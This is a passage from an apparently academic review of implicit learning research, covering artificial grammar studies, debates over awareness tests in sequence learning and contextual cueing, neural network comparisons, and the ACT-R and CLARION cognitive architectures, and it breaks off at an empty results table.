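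### Evidence for something more abstract

Fragments explain a great deal, but Knowlton and Squire argued that people also learn something about the rules. In most experiments, legal strings have higher chunk strength than illegal ones, so the effects of rules and fragments can't be separated. In their experiment with 11 patients, they matched the average chunk strength of legal and illegal test strings, and included strings with high and low chunk strength in each group.

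| Test strings | Accepted by healthy people | Accepted by amnesic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Legal, high chunk strength | 64.6% | 61.4% |
| Legal, low chunk strength | 62.5% | 63.7% |
| Illegal, high chunk strength | 54.9% | 56.8% |
| Illegal, low chunk strength | 28.1% | 30.7% |

Both groups accepted legal strings about equally often, regardless of how familiar the fragments were. They also accepted more than half of the illegal strings with familiar fragments, the mistake the fragment account predicts for TVXR.

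The gap between legal and illegal strings might still come from features that chunk strength does not measure, such as the position of fragments or groups of four or more letters. Someone who had noticed which letters can start a string would reject TVXR and so appear to know the grammar. Perruchet argues that an experimenter can never be sure of having controlled every such regularity, and mentions a similar experiment by other researchers that was undermined by one they had missed. Knowlton and Squire recognized this problem and turned to a test in which no studied fragment could help.

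In this test the grammar stays the same but the letters change. If M becomes B, T becomes D, V becomes F and X becomes G, the string MTTVX turns into BDDFG, which shares no fragment with anything studied. Arthur Reber found in 1969 that people memorising list after list got worse when the grammar changed but not when the letters changed. Knowlton and Squire gave nine amnesic patients and 14 healthy people four sessions with different grammars. Two sessions used the original letters at test and two used new ones. Healthy people averaged about 63 percent with the original letters and 58 percent with the new ones, while the patients averaged 59 and 56 percent. All four averages were above chance.

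The patients scored 3.1 points lower than the healthy group overall, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Knowlton and Squire suspected interference, since the patients had recently studied other grammars with some of the same letters. They may be right, but the difference makes the claim that amnesic patients learn normally a little less certain than it seemed after the first experiment.

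Transfer to new letters shows that people learn something not tied to particular letters, but this need not be the rules of the grammar. A person who had those rules should apply them equally well to any letters, yet scores fell when the letters changed. Perruchet explains the transfer by repetition. MTTVX and BDDFG both have a doubled letter right after the first letter, and a person can notice that without knowing anything about the grammar's paths that produced it. Lotz and Kinder found in 2006 that people do rely on repetitions, both of neighbouring letters and of letters further apart. Redington and Chater built a model that uses only pairs and triplets of letters, and it transferred to new letters better than people do.

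The same explanation covers an experiment with seven-month-old babies. Marcus and colleagues played them made-up sentences such as "gatiti" and "linana", in which the last two syllables match. The babies then listened longer to "wofewo", which breaks the pattern, than to "wofefe", which follows it, although all the syllables were new. A baby could tell the two apart just by detecting when a syllable matches the one before it, although Marcus and colleagues concluded that babies extract algebra-like rules.

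Some adults may also deliberately work out which new letters correspond to which old ones during the test. Gomez reported in 1997 that only people with enough explicit knowledge of the rules transferred. Deliberate reasoning can't explain every case of transfer, since babies don't reason this way and amnesic patients would struggle to recall the strings they needed for comparison.

Knowlton and Squire's best guess was that the abstract knowledge people learn is where repetitions can occur, for instance that one doubled letter can't follow another. This is close to Perruchet's position, and much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to call such knowledge a rule. Neither side's evidence requires Reber's original proposal that people mentally represent the grammar's map of paths.

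### Neural networks on the same task

Artificial grammars suit neural networks because a network can learn which letters follow which without being given the rules. Since the late 1980s, researchers have mostly used recurrent networks for this. A recurrent network receives a string one letter at a time, and its units also receive their own activity from the previous step, so when V arrives after M and T, the network still carries a trace of both. A feedforward network, which has no such loop, receives the whole string at once and processes it in a single pass through its layers.

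*Which Neural Network Architecture matches Human Behavior in Artificial Grammar Learning?* (Alamia, Gauducheau and colleagues, 2019) recounts the early results. In 1989, Cleeremans and colleagues found that the activity inside a trained recurrent network corresponded to the points on the grammar's map, although its training had not included the map. That network had trained on 60,000 strings, while people in these experiments usually see a few dozen. Only two of the 16 earlier models listed in the paper used as few as about 1,000. Kinder and Shanks used 2,880 to train their network model of amnesia. That network's classification of new strings got worse as the learning rate rose, which helps to explain how a network with a low learning rate could model patients who classify normally.

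Alamia and colleagues gave people and networks about the same amount of practice to make the comparison fairer. Their 56 participants each learned one of four grammars. Grammars A and B were maps of paths like Reber's, and B was the more complicated. The other two, the mirror and copy grammars, paired up ten letters. If P is paired with T and N with H, a string that begins PPN must continue with the partners of those letters, in reverse order in the mirror grammar (HTT) and in the same order in the copy grammar (TTH). Chomsky's hierarchy, which ranks grammars by the computing power needed to recognise their strings, places the mirror and copy grammars above A and B.

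Participants sorted 480 strings into two groups, and each string turned green or red to show whether they were right. The experimenters trained networks on 500 strings, adjusting the weights in response to errors. For each grammar, they tried many feedforward and recurrent designs, with 2 to 10 layers and 20 learning rates, and chose the design of each type that came closest to the participants' final accuracy. They then compared how the chosen networks and the participants improved during learning.

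The recurrent networks came closer than the feedforward networks to human performance on grammar A, the mirror grammar and the copy grammar. On grammar B, people and both types of network performed similarly. Alamia and colleagues then trained networks on eight more grammars from earlier experiments. The recurrent networks always did better than the feedforward ones, but their advantage shrank as the grammars became more complicated.

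Alamia and colleagues propose that feedforward networks model implicit learning and recurrent networks model explicit learning, because feedforward networks matched human performance only on grammar B, which people seemed to learn more implicitly than grammar A. On a multiple-choice questionnaire, people who had learned B picked out fewer of the correct answers than people who had learned A. (The paper's discussion at one point calls A the more implicit grammar, but its results suggest that B was.)

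The data support this proposal only weakly. Recurrent networks matched people on grammar B as well as feedforward networks did, so recurrent networks alone are enough for all four grammars. It is also uncertain whether the two types fit B equally well. Alamia and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a difference versus no difference. They took a value above 3 to support a difference and a value below 0.3 to support no difference. The value for grammar B was 0.79, which supports neither.

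The participants' reports are a bigger problem for the proposal that recurrent networks model explicit learning. Nobody who learned grammar A could state any of its rules, so learning it was hardly explicit in the usual sense. Three people worked out the mirror grammar and three the copy grammar. When the experimenters excluded those six and compared accuracy on strings of different lengths, the recurrent networks still fitted better than the feedforward ones, even though the remaining participants could not report what they had learned.

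The two types of network differ in how signals travel between units, which has little to do with the distinction between implicit and explicit learning in people. Both learn by small changes to their weights, and neither tests a hypothesis or reports a rule. Comparing them can show that one wiring pattern predicts people's accuracy better than another, but separate human learning systems would have to differ in more than wiring. The human task also differed from Reber's. His participants memorised strings without knowing that they would have to judge others, whereas these participants knew from the start that they were sorting strings and learned after each one whether they were right, which makes deliberate guessing at rules more likely.

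Alamia and colleagues also interpreted their results as favouring recurrent networks as a model of the human capacity for language. Most of the large language models that have since learned to write fluent English are transformers, which have no recurrent layers. A machine can therefore learn the grammar of a real language without recurrent layers, whether or not the human brain depends on recurrence.

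## Testing whether sequence learning and visual search learning are unconscious

People who judge letter strings can take their time, so conscious memories and deliberate guesses may influence their answers. Sequence learning and visual search tasks leave less room for this, because experimenters measure learning by how fast people respond. People get faster when a sequence or search display repeats, and many say afterwards that they noticed no repetition. Much of the dispute over whether this learning is unconscious is about how to prove that people have no conscious knowledge of what repeated.

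### Two tasks that measure learning by speed

Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced the serial reaction time task in 1987. A signal appears at one of four positions, A, B, C or D, and the participant presses the matching button as quickly as possible. The instructions describe an ordinary reaction-time test, but the positions follow a repeating sequence, such as DBCACBDCBA, with no pause between cycles. People speed up more on the sequence than on random positions. Willingham and colleagues reported in 1989 that 400 trials, or 40 cycles, were enough to produce this advantage, even in people who said they had noticed no sequence. The learning seems to need attention. Nissen and Bullemer found that it almost vanished when people had to count tones at the same time, although later experimenters found exceptions with some sequences.

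In six experiments reported in *Contextual cueing* (Chun and Jiang, 1998), 108 people searched crowded displays for a target. In the usual version of the task, the target is a sideways T among scattered Ls, and participants report which way it points. Half the layouts repeat throughout the session with the target in the same place, and the other half are new each time. People come to find the target faster in the repeated layouts, and by the end of the second experiment they were 50 milliseconds faster. Yet when that experiment's 14 participants later saw repeated and new layouts mixed together, they called 39.3 percent of the repeated ones and 35.1 percent of the new ones familiar, which is close to guessing.

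Contextual cueing may also conflict with Squire's taxonomy. Chun and Elizabeth Phelps reported in 1999 that amnesic patients with hippocampal damage did not benefit from repeated layouts. If healthy people learn the layouts unconsciously, the medial temporal lobe supports some unconscious learning, which Squire denies.

### Two requirements for an awareness test

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, reviewed experiments on conditioning, artificial grammars, sequences and other tasks, and concluded that nobody had yet satisfactorily established unconscious learning. They proposed two requirements for any test of awareness. Under the information criterion, experimenters must ask about the knowledge that improves performance. Under the sensitivity criterion, the test must detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as well as the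 performance measure does.

Experiments from the 1950s show how a test can fail the information criterion. Participants said whatever words came to mind, and the experimenter murmured "umhmm" after each plural noun. Participants began to produce more plural nouns but could not say what the experimenter was rewarding. Dulany discovered in 1961 that they believed they should stay within one category of things. Someone who had said "emeralds" and heard the murmur might go on to "rubies", which is also a plural noun. This belief was wrong, but it was conscious and it explained why they produced more plurals. An experimenter who asked only about plurals would have missed it.

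The sequence DBCACBDCBA has a similar flaw. B and C each appear three times in every ten trials, and A and D only twice. A person who has learned that B and C are common will respond faster than someone shown random positions, without knowing anything about the order. Shanks and colleagues therefore added a control group whose irregular series had the same proportions of each position. People who had trained on the real sequence but reported no knowledge of it did not speed up significantly more than this group. If they had learned only the frequencies, questions about the order would not have revealed what they knew.

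Verbal report often fails the sensitivity criterion. People can recognize things they cannot recall unaided, and an interview after the session provides none of the cues that were present during it, such as the screen, the buttons and the preceding signals. Nissen and Bullemer's prediction test restores most of these cues. Participants see the signals again and say, without time pressure, where the next one will appear. In Willingham and colleagues' experiment, people who had reported no sequence were right 42.6 percent of the time in the first block of predictions, against 38.7 percent for untrained people, which was not a statistically significant difference. But when Shanks and colleagues repeated the comparison, the trained group averaged 5.7 correct out of the first ten predictions, against 2.7 for the untrained group. At least some of the knowledge that people had failed to report was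 available when they had to predict.

Shanks and St. John also doubt that most evidence from amnesia bears on this question. Forgetting a training session does not show that the learning was unconscious, because a patient can still consciously know what the session taught, just as most people know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering when they learned it.

### Too few participants to detect awareness

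Even a well-designed awareness test can fail to detect awareness if too few people take it. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) covers 73 studies of contextual cueing, which contained 181 statistical tests of awareness. If participants had known nothing about the repeated layouts, about 5 percent of these tests should have been significant by chance, but 21.5 percent were. Participants also scored above chance, significantly or not, in about two-thirds of the cases, compared with the half expected from guessing.

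The individual experiments missed this because they were small, with a median of 16 participants. Across the 96 tests that gave enough detail, the average awareness effect was 0.31 standard deviations, so the group's average score exceeded chance by about a third of the typical spread between people. An experiment with 16 people has about a 21 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. This probability is called statistical power, and it almost exactly matches the share of significant results that Vadillo and colleagues found. Reaching the conventional 80 percent would take 84 participants.

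A recognition test should also produce a weak score if people consciously remember a few layouts. Suppose someone has seen 12 repeated layouts, recognises two of them for certain, and guesses on everything else. That person will call about 58 percent of the repeated layouts familiar and 50 percent of the new ones. *Global Repetition Influences Contextual Cueing* reports similar rates, 58.4 and 50.3 percent, for 83 people combined from three experiments. The difference was on the border of statistical significance. In one experiment with 28 participants, recognition did not differ significantly from guessing.

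The pattern of significant results is not what we would expect if selective publication had inflated their share. Chance findings should be most common in the crudest experiments, but Vadillo and colleagues found more significant results where the awareness test had more trials. The estimate of 0.31 may still be too high, because researchers who found no awareness often left out the figures needed to calculate an effect. Even without the individually significant tests, the average was 0.16 and reliably above zero.

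This is good evidence that many of these samples contained some awareness, but weaker evidence that awareness produced the faster searches, because a person might learn the layouts both consciously and unconsciously. A separate analysis by Vadillo and colleagues also offers some support for unconscious learning. Most of the individual results favoured no awareness, though never strongly, while some of the others strongly favoured awareness.

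### Selecting the people who seem unaware

When a group shows some awareness, researchers often exclude everyone who scored above chance on the awareness test. If the remaining people still show learning, the researchers conclude that the learning was unconscious. But people can score low through bad luck as well as lack of knowledge, so selecting low scorers also selects people who had some awareness but were unlucky on the test.

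*The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* illustrates the problem with an example about food additives. The additives' true toxicity averages 50 units with a standard deviation of 10, and the measuring equipment adds random error with a standard deviation of 5. A researcher picks the five additives with the lowest readings. Those readings average about 36.4, but the five additives' true toxicity averages 39.1. This is regression to the mean, and it occurs because additives whose toxicity the equipment happened to underestimate were more likely to be picked.

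Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, showed that the same thing happens with awareness. He simulated 200 people who each had a single amount of knowledge, S, that affected both of their scores:

speed gain in milliseconds = 100 × S + random error,

awareness score = 0.3 × S + random error.

In the simulation, S averaged 1 and there was no separate unconscious knowledge. The whole group gained 101 milliseconds on average. People whose awareness scores were zero or lower gained 64 milliseconds, which a researcher would have called unconscious learning. But most of them had some awareness that error in the test had hidden. In the extreme case, if an experimenter labeled people "aware" or "unaware" by tossing a coin, the "unaware" group would learn just as well as everyone else.

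The criticism also applies to one of the standard examples of nondeclarative memory. Clark and Squire conditioned people to blink at a sound that came before a puff of air, then asked them 17 questions about how the sounds and the puff were related. People who answered 12 or fewer correctly counted as unaware, but they had still learned to blink when the sound overlapped with the puff. When a gap separated the two, only aware people learned. Shanks points out that awareness and conditioning were almost uncorrelated when the sound and puff overlapped, but correlated at about 0.7 when there was a gap. Regression to the mean therefore predicts that people selected as unaware would seem to learn unconsciously only in the overlapping condition. He admits that this does not explain why the correlations differed. Clark and Squire's view that only conditioning across a gap requires awareness would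 explain the difference, but they cannot establish that view by selecting unaware people.

### Putting speed and recognition on one scale

In *No evidence for contextual cueing beyond explicit recognition*, Meyen, Vadillo and colleagues (2023) argue that a clear gain in speed alongside near-chance recognition does not by itself show that people's responses contain more knowledge than they can report, because the first measures an average difference and the second measures the accuracy of individual guesses. In their example, newborn boys and girls differ in average weight by about 100 grams, a difference that anyone who weighs several hundred babies will find. But individual weights vary with a standard deviation of about 400 grams, so someone who guesses a baby's sex from its weight will be right only about 55 percent of the time. The clear average difference and the poor guesses rely on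 exactly the same information.

Search times also vary greatly from trial to trial, because a participant sometimes finds the T at once and sometimes only after checking nearly every letter. Experimenters find a reliable average difference because they collect hundreds of trials, whereas the recognition test often has only 24.

Meyen and colleagues therefore converted both results to d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well a score separates repeated layouts from new ones. A d′ of zero means no separation. For the recognition test,

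d′ = z(share of repeated layouts called familiar) − z(share of new layouts called familiar),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For the search task, they asked how well someone could pick out the repeated layouts using only the search times. Where they had every trial, they split each person's times at the median, labelled the faster half "repeated" and the slower half "new", and scored these labels as if they were answers in a recognition test. For older studies that had published only summary statistics, they estimated

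d′ = average time difference ÷ trial-to-trial standard deviation.

Published statistics combine the trial-to-trial variation with differences between people in how much they benefit from repetition, so Meyen and colleagues had to assume a ratio between the two. They chose a ratio higher than almost all the ratios they found in five studies with complete data. A higher ratio tends to make the search task look more sensitive, which favours the conclusion that the learning is unconscious.

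For Chun and Jiang's second experiment, the conversion gives these values. The last column shows how often an unbiased guesser with that d′ would be right.

| Task | Original result | d′ | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50 milliseconds faster on repeated layouts | 0.24 | 55% |
| Recognition | 39.3% of repeated and 35.1% of new layouts called familiar | 0.11 | 52% |

The final step is to subtract one d′ from the other. The search task's d′ is higher by 0.13, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.29 to 0.55, so the experiment cannot show that search times carried more information than people's answers did.

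Meyen and colleagues repeated the procedure for 56 experiments and conditions from 20 studies. The evidence favoured no advantage for the search task in 28 of them and was inconclusive in 24. The other four favoured an advantage, but all came from one study in which people responded faster to the "repeated" layouts in the first block, before any layout had repeated, probably because those layouts were easier to search.

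The reanalysis does not prove that contextual cueing is conscious. Eye and hand movements add noise to search times, so the knowledge that guides the search may be better than the d′ calculated from those times suggests. Meyen and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that recognition answers are noisy too, and that anyone who claims a second, unconscious source of knowledge should have to demonstrate it.

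### Scores that say little about individuals

Another argument for unconscious learning is that how much people benefit from repeated layouts is barely related to how well they recognise them. The largest test, by Colagiuri and Livesey, had 766 participants and found a correlation of 0.03. With a sample that size, chance alone is unlikely to have hidden a large correlation.

Unreliable scores could have hidden one, however. If a person would score quite differently on taking the same test again, that score cannot correlate strongly with anything else. The expected correlation is

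observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2),

where reliability is the correlation of a test with a repetition of itself. If the reliabilities were 0.1 and 0.4, a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.1. Meyen and colleagues also compared the two d′ values separately for each of the 766 people. Only 48 of them, or 6.3 percent, had significantly higher sensitivity in the search task, close to the 5 percent that chance alone would produce.

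Sequence learning has a related problem. Han, Thompson and Reber (2025), in *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning*, used a game-like task in which circles move down a screen and players press a key as each one reaches its target. The circles follow a repeating sequence of 12 positions. Across four experiments, players learned between two and twelve sequences. Each group improved on every sequence, but the people who learned one sequence best were no better than others at learning the next, though measures of processing speed did show stable differences between people. Han and colleagues suggest that everyone learns from practice at about the same rate. If so, differences in people's learning scores are mostly noise, and comparing those scores with awareness scores will reveal little about whether the learning is conscious.

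### The case for unconscious learning

The same task provides one of the better arguments for unconscious learning. Han and colleagues report that memorising the whole sequence before practising did not improve players' performance, probably because the task depends on precisely timed responses. Conscious knowledge of the order therefore cannot explain why practice helps. Unlike an argument based on a failed awareness test, this one does not require proof that players lacked awareness. However, it does not establish what players learn from practice. If they learn the timing of their movements, asking them about the order of the circles would not test that knowledge, and so would fail Shanks and St. John's information criterion.

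Some defenders have tried to meet the sensitivity criterion. Stadler trained four people for thousands of trials on a complicated sequence, then asked them to predict the last position in each of 48 series. They got 13, 11, 11 and 11 right, where guessing would give 12. Shanks and St. John object that participants received no feedback and may have forgotten the sequence during the test. This is possible, but they offer no evidence of it. The small sample is a more serious weakness. In *Implicit, long-term spatial contextual memory* (2003), Chun and Jiang tested contextual cueing again, using a recognition test that closely matched the search task, and again found no conscious memory. Telling people to memorise the layouts did not improve their learning.

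Unconscious knowledge can also raise scores on an awareness test, because someone may predict the next position correctly by following a hunch. In 2001 Arnaud Destrebecqz and Axel Cleeremans tried to separate conscious from unconscious knowledge by asking trained participants to press the keys in an order *unlike* the one they had practised. A person who consciously knows a sequence should be able to avoid it, but participants who had trained with no pause between a response and the next signal still produced parts of it more often than chance. This result is not secure, because Leonora Wilkinson and Shanks found in 2004 that their participants could withhold the sequence under similar conditions.

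Other researchers use subjective measures, in which participants say how confident they are in each answer or whether they are guessing. If people who believe they are guessing still do better than chance, they have knowledge they are unaware of. But people differ in what they call guessing, and a cautious person may say an answer is a guess when it is based on a faint memory.

*Implicit learning of social information in contextual cueing* (Hong and Kim, 2026) provides recent evidence for unconscious learning. In the first experiment, 20 students searched for a woman's face among ten men's faces. Half the women always appeared with the same five men, while all the faces changed position on every trial. In the second half of the session, students took 1.38 seconds to find these women and 1.45 seconds to find the others. None reported noticing the pairings. When asked to match eight women with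 their groups of men, they were right 11.88 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent expected from guessing. The search advantage looked similar when Hong and Kim left out the five students who had scored above chance.

The matching test is more informative than its size suggests, because the group would have scored about 23 percent if every student had known just one pairing and guessed the rest. But the test could easily have missed knowledge held by only a few students, and leaving out the highest scorers brings back the problem of regression to the mean. The learning itself is also uncertain. Hong and Kim found it in an unplanned comparison of the two halves of the session, but their analysis of all eight stages did not support it.

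### What the evidence supports

Critics and defenders have begun to agree on methods. In the 2025 paper *Studying unconscious processing*, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues brought together 32 researchers, including Shanks, Vadillo, Meyen, Cleeremans and Dienes. The group approved ten recommendations, each by a majority of at least two-thirds, and listed nine issues on which it could not agree. The group counted people as conscious of something if they could report having perceived it when asked. But the paper is mainly about stimuli that people do not consciously see, such as a word flashed too briefly to read. Its definition of unconscious processing excludes cases in which people see the stimuli and miss only their pattern or the stimuli's effect on them, as in both sequence learning and contextual cueing. Some of the recommendations also apply to these kinds of learning, but the paper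 does not settle whether either is unconscious.

People often learn more than they mention when an experimenter asks what they noticed. No reanalysis has overturned this claim, and it is enough to call the learning implicit in the everyday sense. A stronger claim is that people learn with no conscious knowledge of what helps them. Contextual cueing provides little support for this, because a weak conscious memory could explain both the faster searches and the slightly better-than-chance recognition. Sequence learning provides more, especially the finding that memorising the order does not help, but researchers have not yet shown that people are unaware of what practice teaches them.

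If contextual cueing does depend on a weak conscious memory, it would no longer be an exception to Squire's taxonomy. It would be a form of declarative memory that is too weak for healthy people to notice. Amnesic patients would fail to benefit from repeated layouts for the same reason they fail to remember last night's dinner.

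## ACT-R and CLARION, two architectures with separate kinds of knowledge

While psychologists argued over whether people learn unconsciously, other researchers built separate kinds of knowledge into computer models of the mind. Many of these models run on a cognitive architecture, a program whose memory systems and learning methods stay the same from one task to the next. To simulate mental arithmetic or air traffic control, a modeller adds only the knowledge the task requires. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued for this approach in 1990 because psychologists had been producing a separate small theory for every phenomenon.

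ACT-R and CLARION both represent skills separately from knowledge that people can state. In ACT-R, a learner typically starts with facts and instructions and turns them into skills through practice, which modellers call top-down learning. CLARION also allows bottom-up learning, in which the learner acquires a skill first and then works out explicit rules from it.

### How ACT-R turns facts into skills

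ACT-R grew out of John Anderson's work on the declarative/procedural distinction in the 1970s. It has two units of knowledge, which Anderson (1996) describes in *ACT* as simple encodings of objects and of transformations. A chunk encodes an object or fact as a small record with labelled slots. The chunk for 3 + 4 = 7, for example, has a slot for each of the three numbers. A production rule encodes a transformation by pairing a condition with an action:

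IF the goal is to add two digits and memory supplies their sum, THEN write down the sum.

ACT-R works in cycles. In each one it finds the rules that match the current goal, picks one, fetches any chunk the rule needs, and carries out the action. If several rules match, it favours the one with the highest expected value. Lebiere, Wallach and Taatgen (1998), in *Implicit and explicit learning in ACT-R*, define this value as

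value = P × G − C,

where P is the probability that the rule will achieve the goal, G is what the goal is worth, and C is the cost of getting there. For a goal worth 20, a rule that succeeds 90 percent of the time at a cost of 5 has a value of 13. A quicker rule that succeeds 60 percent of the time at a cost of 1 has a value of 11, so ACT-R would usually choose the slower one. It adds random noise to the values, which makes its choices vary as people's do.

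Whether ACT-R can fetch a chunk depends on the chunk's activation. The main part of this is base-level activation, B, which reflects how often and how recently the model has used the chunk:

B = ln Σ t^(−0.5).

Here t is the time in seconds since one past use, and Σ adds up the terms for all past uses. Suppose a person used a fact 1, 10 and 100 seconds ago. The three terms are 1, 0.32 and 0.10, which add up to 1.42, so B is about 0.35. After another 100 seconds without use, the times are 101, 110 and 200 seconds, the terms add up to 0.27, and B falls to about −1.33. Chunks related to the current goal get extra activation, and noise raises or lowers every chunk's activation a little. ACT-R retrieves more active chunks faster and cannot retrieve a chunk whose activation is below a threshold, so a fact that is easy to retrieve now may be impossible to retrieve two minutes later.

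A beginner in ACT-R stores instructions as chunks and uses general rules to look them up and follow them one at a time. This is slow, and each lookup can fail. Practice removes the lookups through a process called compilation. CogSci Summaries, a website of notes on research papers, illustrates it with a phone number. At first, a person who wants to call Mary has to retrieve her number and then dial it. With practice, the number becomes part of a new rule:

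IF the goal is to dial Mary's number, THEN dial 432-2815.

In recent versions of ACT-R, compilation merges two consecutive rules into one, which includes any fact that the first rule retrieved for the second. In *Production Compilation*, Taatgen and Lee used this mechanism to model how people learn a simulated air traffic control task. A compiled rule might be that a DC-10 can land on a wet runway, which the model can apply without recalling the instruction.

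Compiled knowledge is faster but harder to report and less flexible. ACT-R assumes that people cannot consciously inspect their production rules (Taatgen and Wallach, 2002, *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based*). A rule also works only from condition to action. Someone who has stored "A goes with B" as a chunk can retrieve it from either letter, but someone with only the rule "IF A, THEN B" cannot use it to get from B to A.

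Anderson and Jon Fincham used this difference to test which kind of knowledge people acquire. Participants memorised facts such as "Hockey was played on Saturday at 3 and then on Monday at 1", and then learned that each fact was an example of a rule. For hockey, the second game is two days later and two hours earlier in the day, so a first game on Wednesday at 8 means a second one on Friday at 6. People who practise only in this direction and then struggle to work out the first game from the second have probably learned a one-way rule. Taatgen and Wallach conclude that people mainly learned rules in this task but also remembered some individual examples.

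Zhang (2026) objects in *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings* that ACT-R's "procedural" knowledge is not what most people mean by the term. A rule for adding digits expresses an understanding of numbers, which is quite unlike knowing how to ride a bicycle. This matters for any comparison with amnesia, because a rule for which number to dial does not explain how H.M. learned mirror drawing. Rigid rules also fit human skill imperfectly, because practice often helps people solve similar problems as well as the ones they practised. Taatgen, Huss and colleagues therefore attached conditions and expected results to individual actions in *The Acquisition of Robust and Flexible Cognitive Skills*, which let their model become more flexible as well as faster.

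Newell's architecture, Soar, originally kept all its long-term knowledge as rules. When it solves a problem that its rules don't cover directly, it generalises the solution into a new rule. Soar's builders call this rule a chunk, although a chunk in ACT-R is a fact. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) notes that this learning makes a program faster at problems it could already solve, but can leave it with so many rules that it slows down again. Taatgen and Wallach found Soar's purely symbolic design poorly suited to modelling gradual learning and forgetting. Later versions of Soar added some non-symbolic elements and separate memories for facts and events.

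### How CLARION turns skills into rules

The cognitive scientist Ron Sun designed CLARION to model skills that people acquire without instruction. *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning* (Sun, Merrill and Peterson, 1998) cites experiments in which people improved at a task before they could explain it. The participants may have known more than they reported, but bottom-up learning requires only that people can perform a task before they can state useful rules for it, whether or not the skill is unconscious.

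CLARION has two levels that learn side by side. The lower level is a neural network trained by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that keeps a separate estimate, called a Q-value, for each action in each situation. Its corrections also take expected future rewards into account:

new Q(x, a) = Q(x, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a)].

The agent was in situation x, took action a, received reward r and ended up in situation y. The term max Q(y, b) is the value of the best action b in y, and γ (gamma) sets how much future rewards count. Suppose a submarine in a minefield turns left, an action with a Q-value of 0.2. The turn brings no immediate reward but leads to a position where the best action is worth 0.8. If γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the value of turning left rises from 0.2 to 0.252. Over many attempts, value spreads backward from the target to the moves that led there. Because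 CLARION uses a network instead of a table of values, it makes each update by adjusting the network's weights.

The upper level contains explicit rules, such as "if a mine is near and straight ahead, turn left". CLARION creates a rule when an action chosen by the lower level turns out well, which it defines as

r + γ × max Q(y, b) − Q(x, a) > threshold.

The left-hand side is the same quantity that corrects the Q-value, so a rule forms when an action turns out better than the network expected by a large enough margin. The new rule applies only to the exact situation in which the action succeeded. CLARION then tries to widen it if it works and narrow it if it fails. To compare two possible conditions, A and B, for the same action, it calculates

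IG(A, B) = log₂[(PM(A) + 1) ÷ (PM(A) + NM(A) + 2)] − log₂[(PM(B) + 1) ÷ (PM(B) + NM(B) + 2)],

where PM counts the times the action succeeded under a condition and NM the times it failed. The added 1 and 2 keep a condition with very few trials from looking perfect or hopeless.

Suppose turning left has succeeded 8 times out of 10 when a mine was near. The first fraction is then 9 ÷ 12, or 0.75. If turning left has succeeded 49 times out of 98 across all situations, the second fraction is 0.5 and IG is about 0.58. The rule does better than turning left regardless of the situation, so CLARION checks whether to expand it. If the wider condition "near or very near" has a record of 12 successes in 14, its fraction is 0.81, which is higher than 0.75, so CLARION adopts it. CLARION narrows a rule that does badly compared with taking the same action regardless of the situation, if a narrower condition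 has a better record. It deletes a rule that has become so narrow that it matches no situation.

To choose an action, CLARION combines the two levels:

score = w₁ × rule + w₂ × Q-value,

where "rule" is 1 if a rule recommends the action and 0 if none does. Suppose w₁ is 0.2 and w₂ is 0.8. A rule recommends action A, whose Q-value is 0.3, so A scores 0.2 + 0.24 = 0.44. No rule recommends action B, but its Q-value is 0.6, so B scores 0.48 and wins. The win isn't certain, because CLARION chooses at random with probabilities that depend on the scores. At the level of randomness used in some of its simulations, it would choose B about 98 percent of the time. If both weights were 0.5, A would win by 0.65 to 0.30.

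### Steering through a minefield

Sun and colleagues tested CLARION on a task in which people had to steer a simulated submarine through 60 mines to a target within 200 steps. Gauges showed fuel, the direction and distance of the target, and nearby mines. The mines were in new places every time, so memorising a route did not help. In the standard condition, participants made 100 attempts a day for five days.

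Other groups practised under conditions meant to strengthen or weaken explicit thinking. People who watched replays of a few attempts and said what they had been thinking did better than people who did not. But those who had to do this for 15 of their 25 attempts almost stopped learning. They succeeded 10 percent of the time, against 33 percent for people who did it for only a few attempts, and their rate was about 3 percent if one unusually good participant is excluded. Having to listen for words from a particular category while steering also hurt learning in another group.

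CLARION reproduced all these effects. In the three conditions that Sun and colleagues compared most closely, its learning curves correlated with the human ones at between 0.82 and 0.91. Any two curves that rise with practice will correlate, so these high correlations are not surprising. Sun and colleagues also found no significant difference between people and the model in how much each condition changed performance, but each comparison involved only ten people and ten runs of the model and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

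The match also depended on how the researchers represented each condition. For ordinary verbalizing, they lowered the learning thresholds so that CLARION would learn more rules, and let it replay stored attempts. They lowered the thresholds further for heavy verbalizing and raised them for people doing two tasks at once. A few more rules helped the model while many more hurt it, which is informative, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they could not directly check how much each level contributed in people.

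### Running a sugar factory

CLARION's other main tests were process-control tasks, in which people try to keep a simulated system at a target level. Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent introduced the best known of these, the sugar factory, in 1984. On each trial, the participant sets the size of the workforce and then sees how much sugar the factory has produced. Both quantities have 12 levels, and the hidden equation is

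P = 2 × W − P₁ + N,

where P is the new output, W the workforce, P₁ the previous output, and N a random −1, 0 or +1.

A constant workforce does not produce constant output. If output starts at level 6 and the participant always chooses workforce level 9, output alternates between 12 and 6, apart from the random changes. People still improve with practice. Berry and Broadbent found that as people got better at controlling the system, they did not get better at answering questions about how it behaved, so the task became a standard example of implicit learning.

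In 1989, William Stanley and colleagues gave different kinds of help to people doing this task. They also used a version in which participants tried to keep a simulated person "very friendly" by choosing how friendly to be themselves. One group explained its thinking after every ten trials. A second group saw 12 examples of correct responses, and a third learned the simple rule of choosing the level halfway between the current output and the target. *The Interaction of Explicit and Implicit Learning* (Slusarz and Sun, 2001) compared CLARION's scores with the participants' scores. The table shows the average number of trials on target out of every ten, counting those one level above or below the target.

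| Group | Factory: people | Factory: CLARION | Person: people | Person: CLARION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
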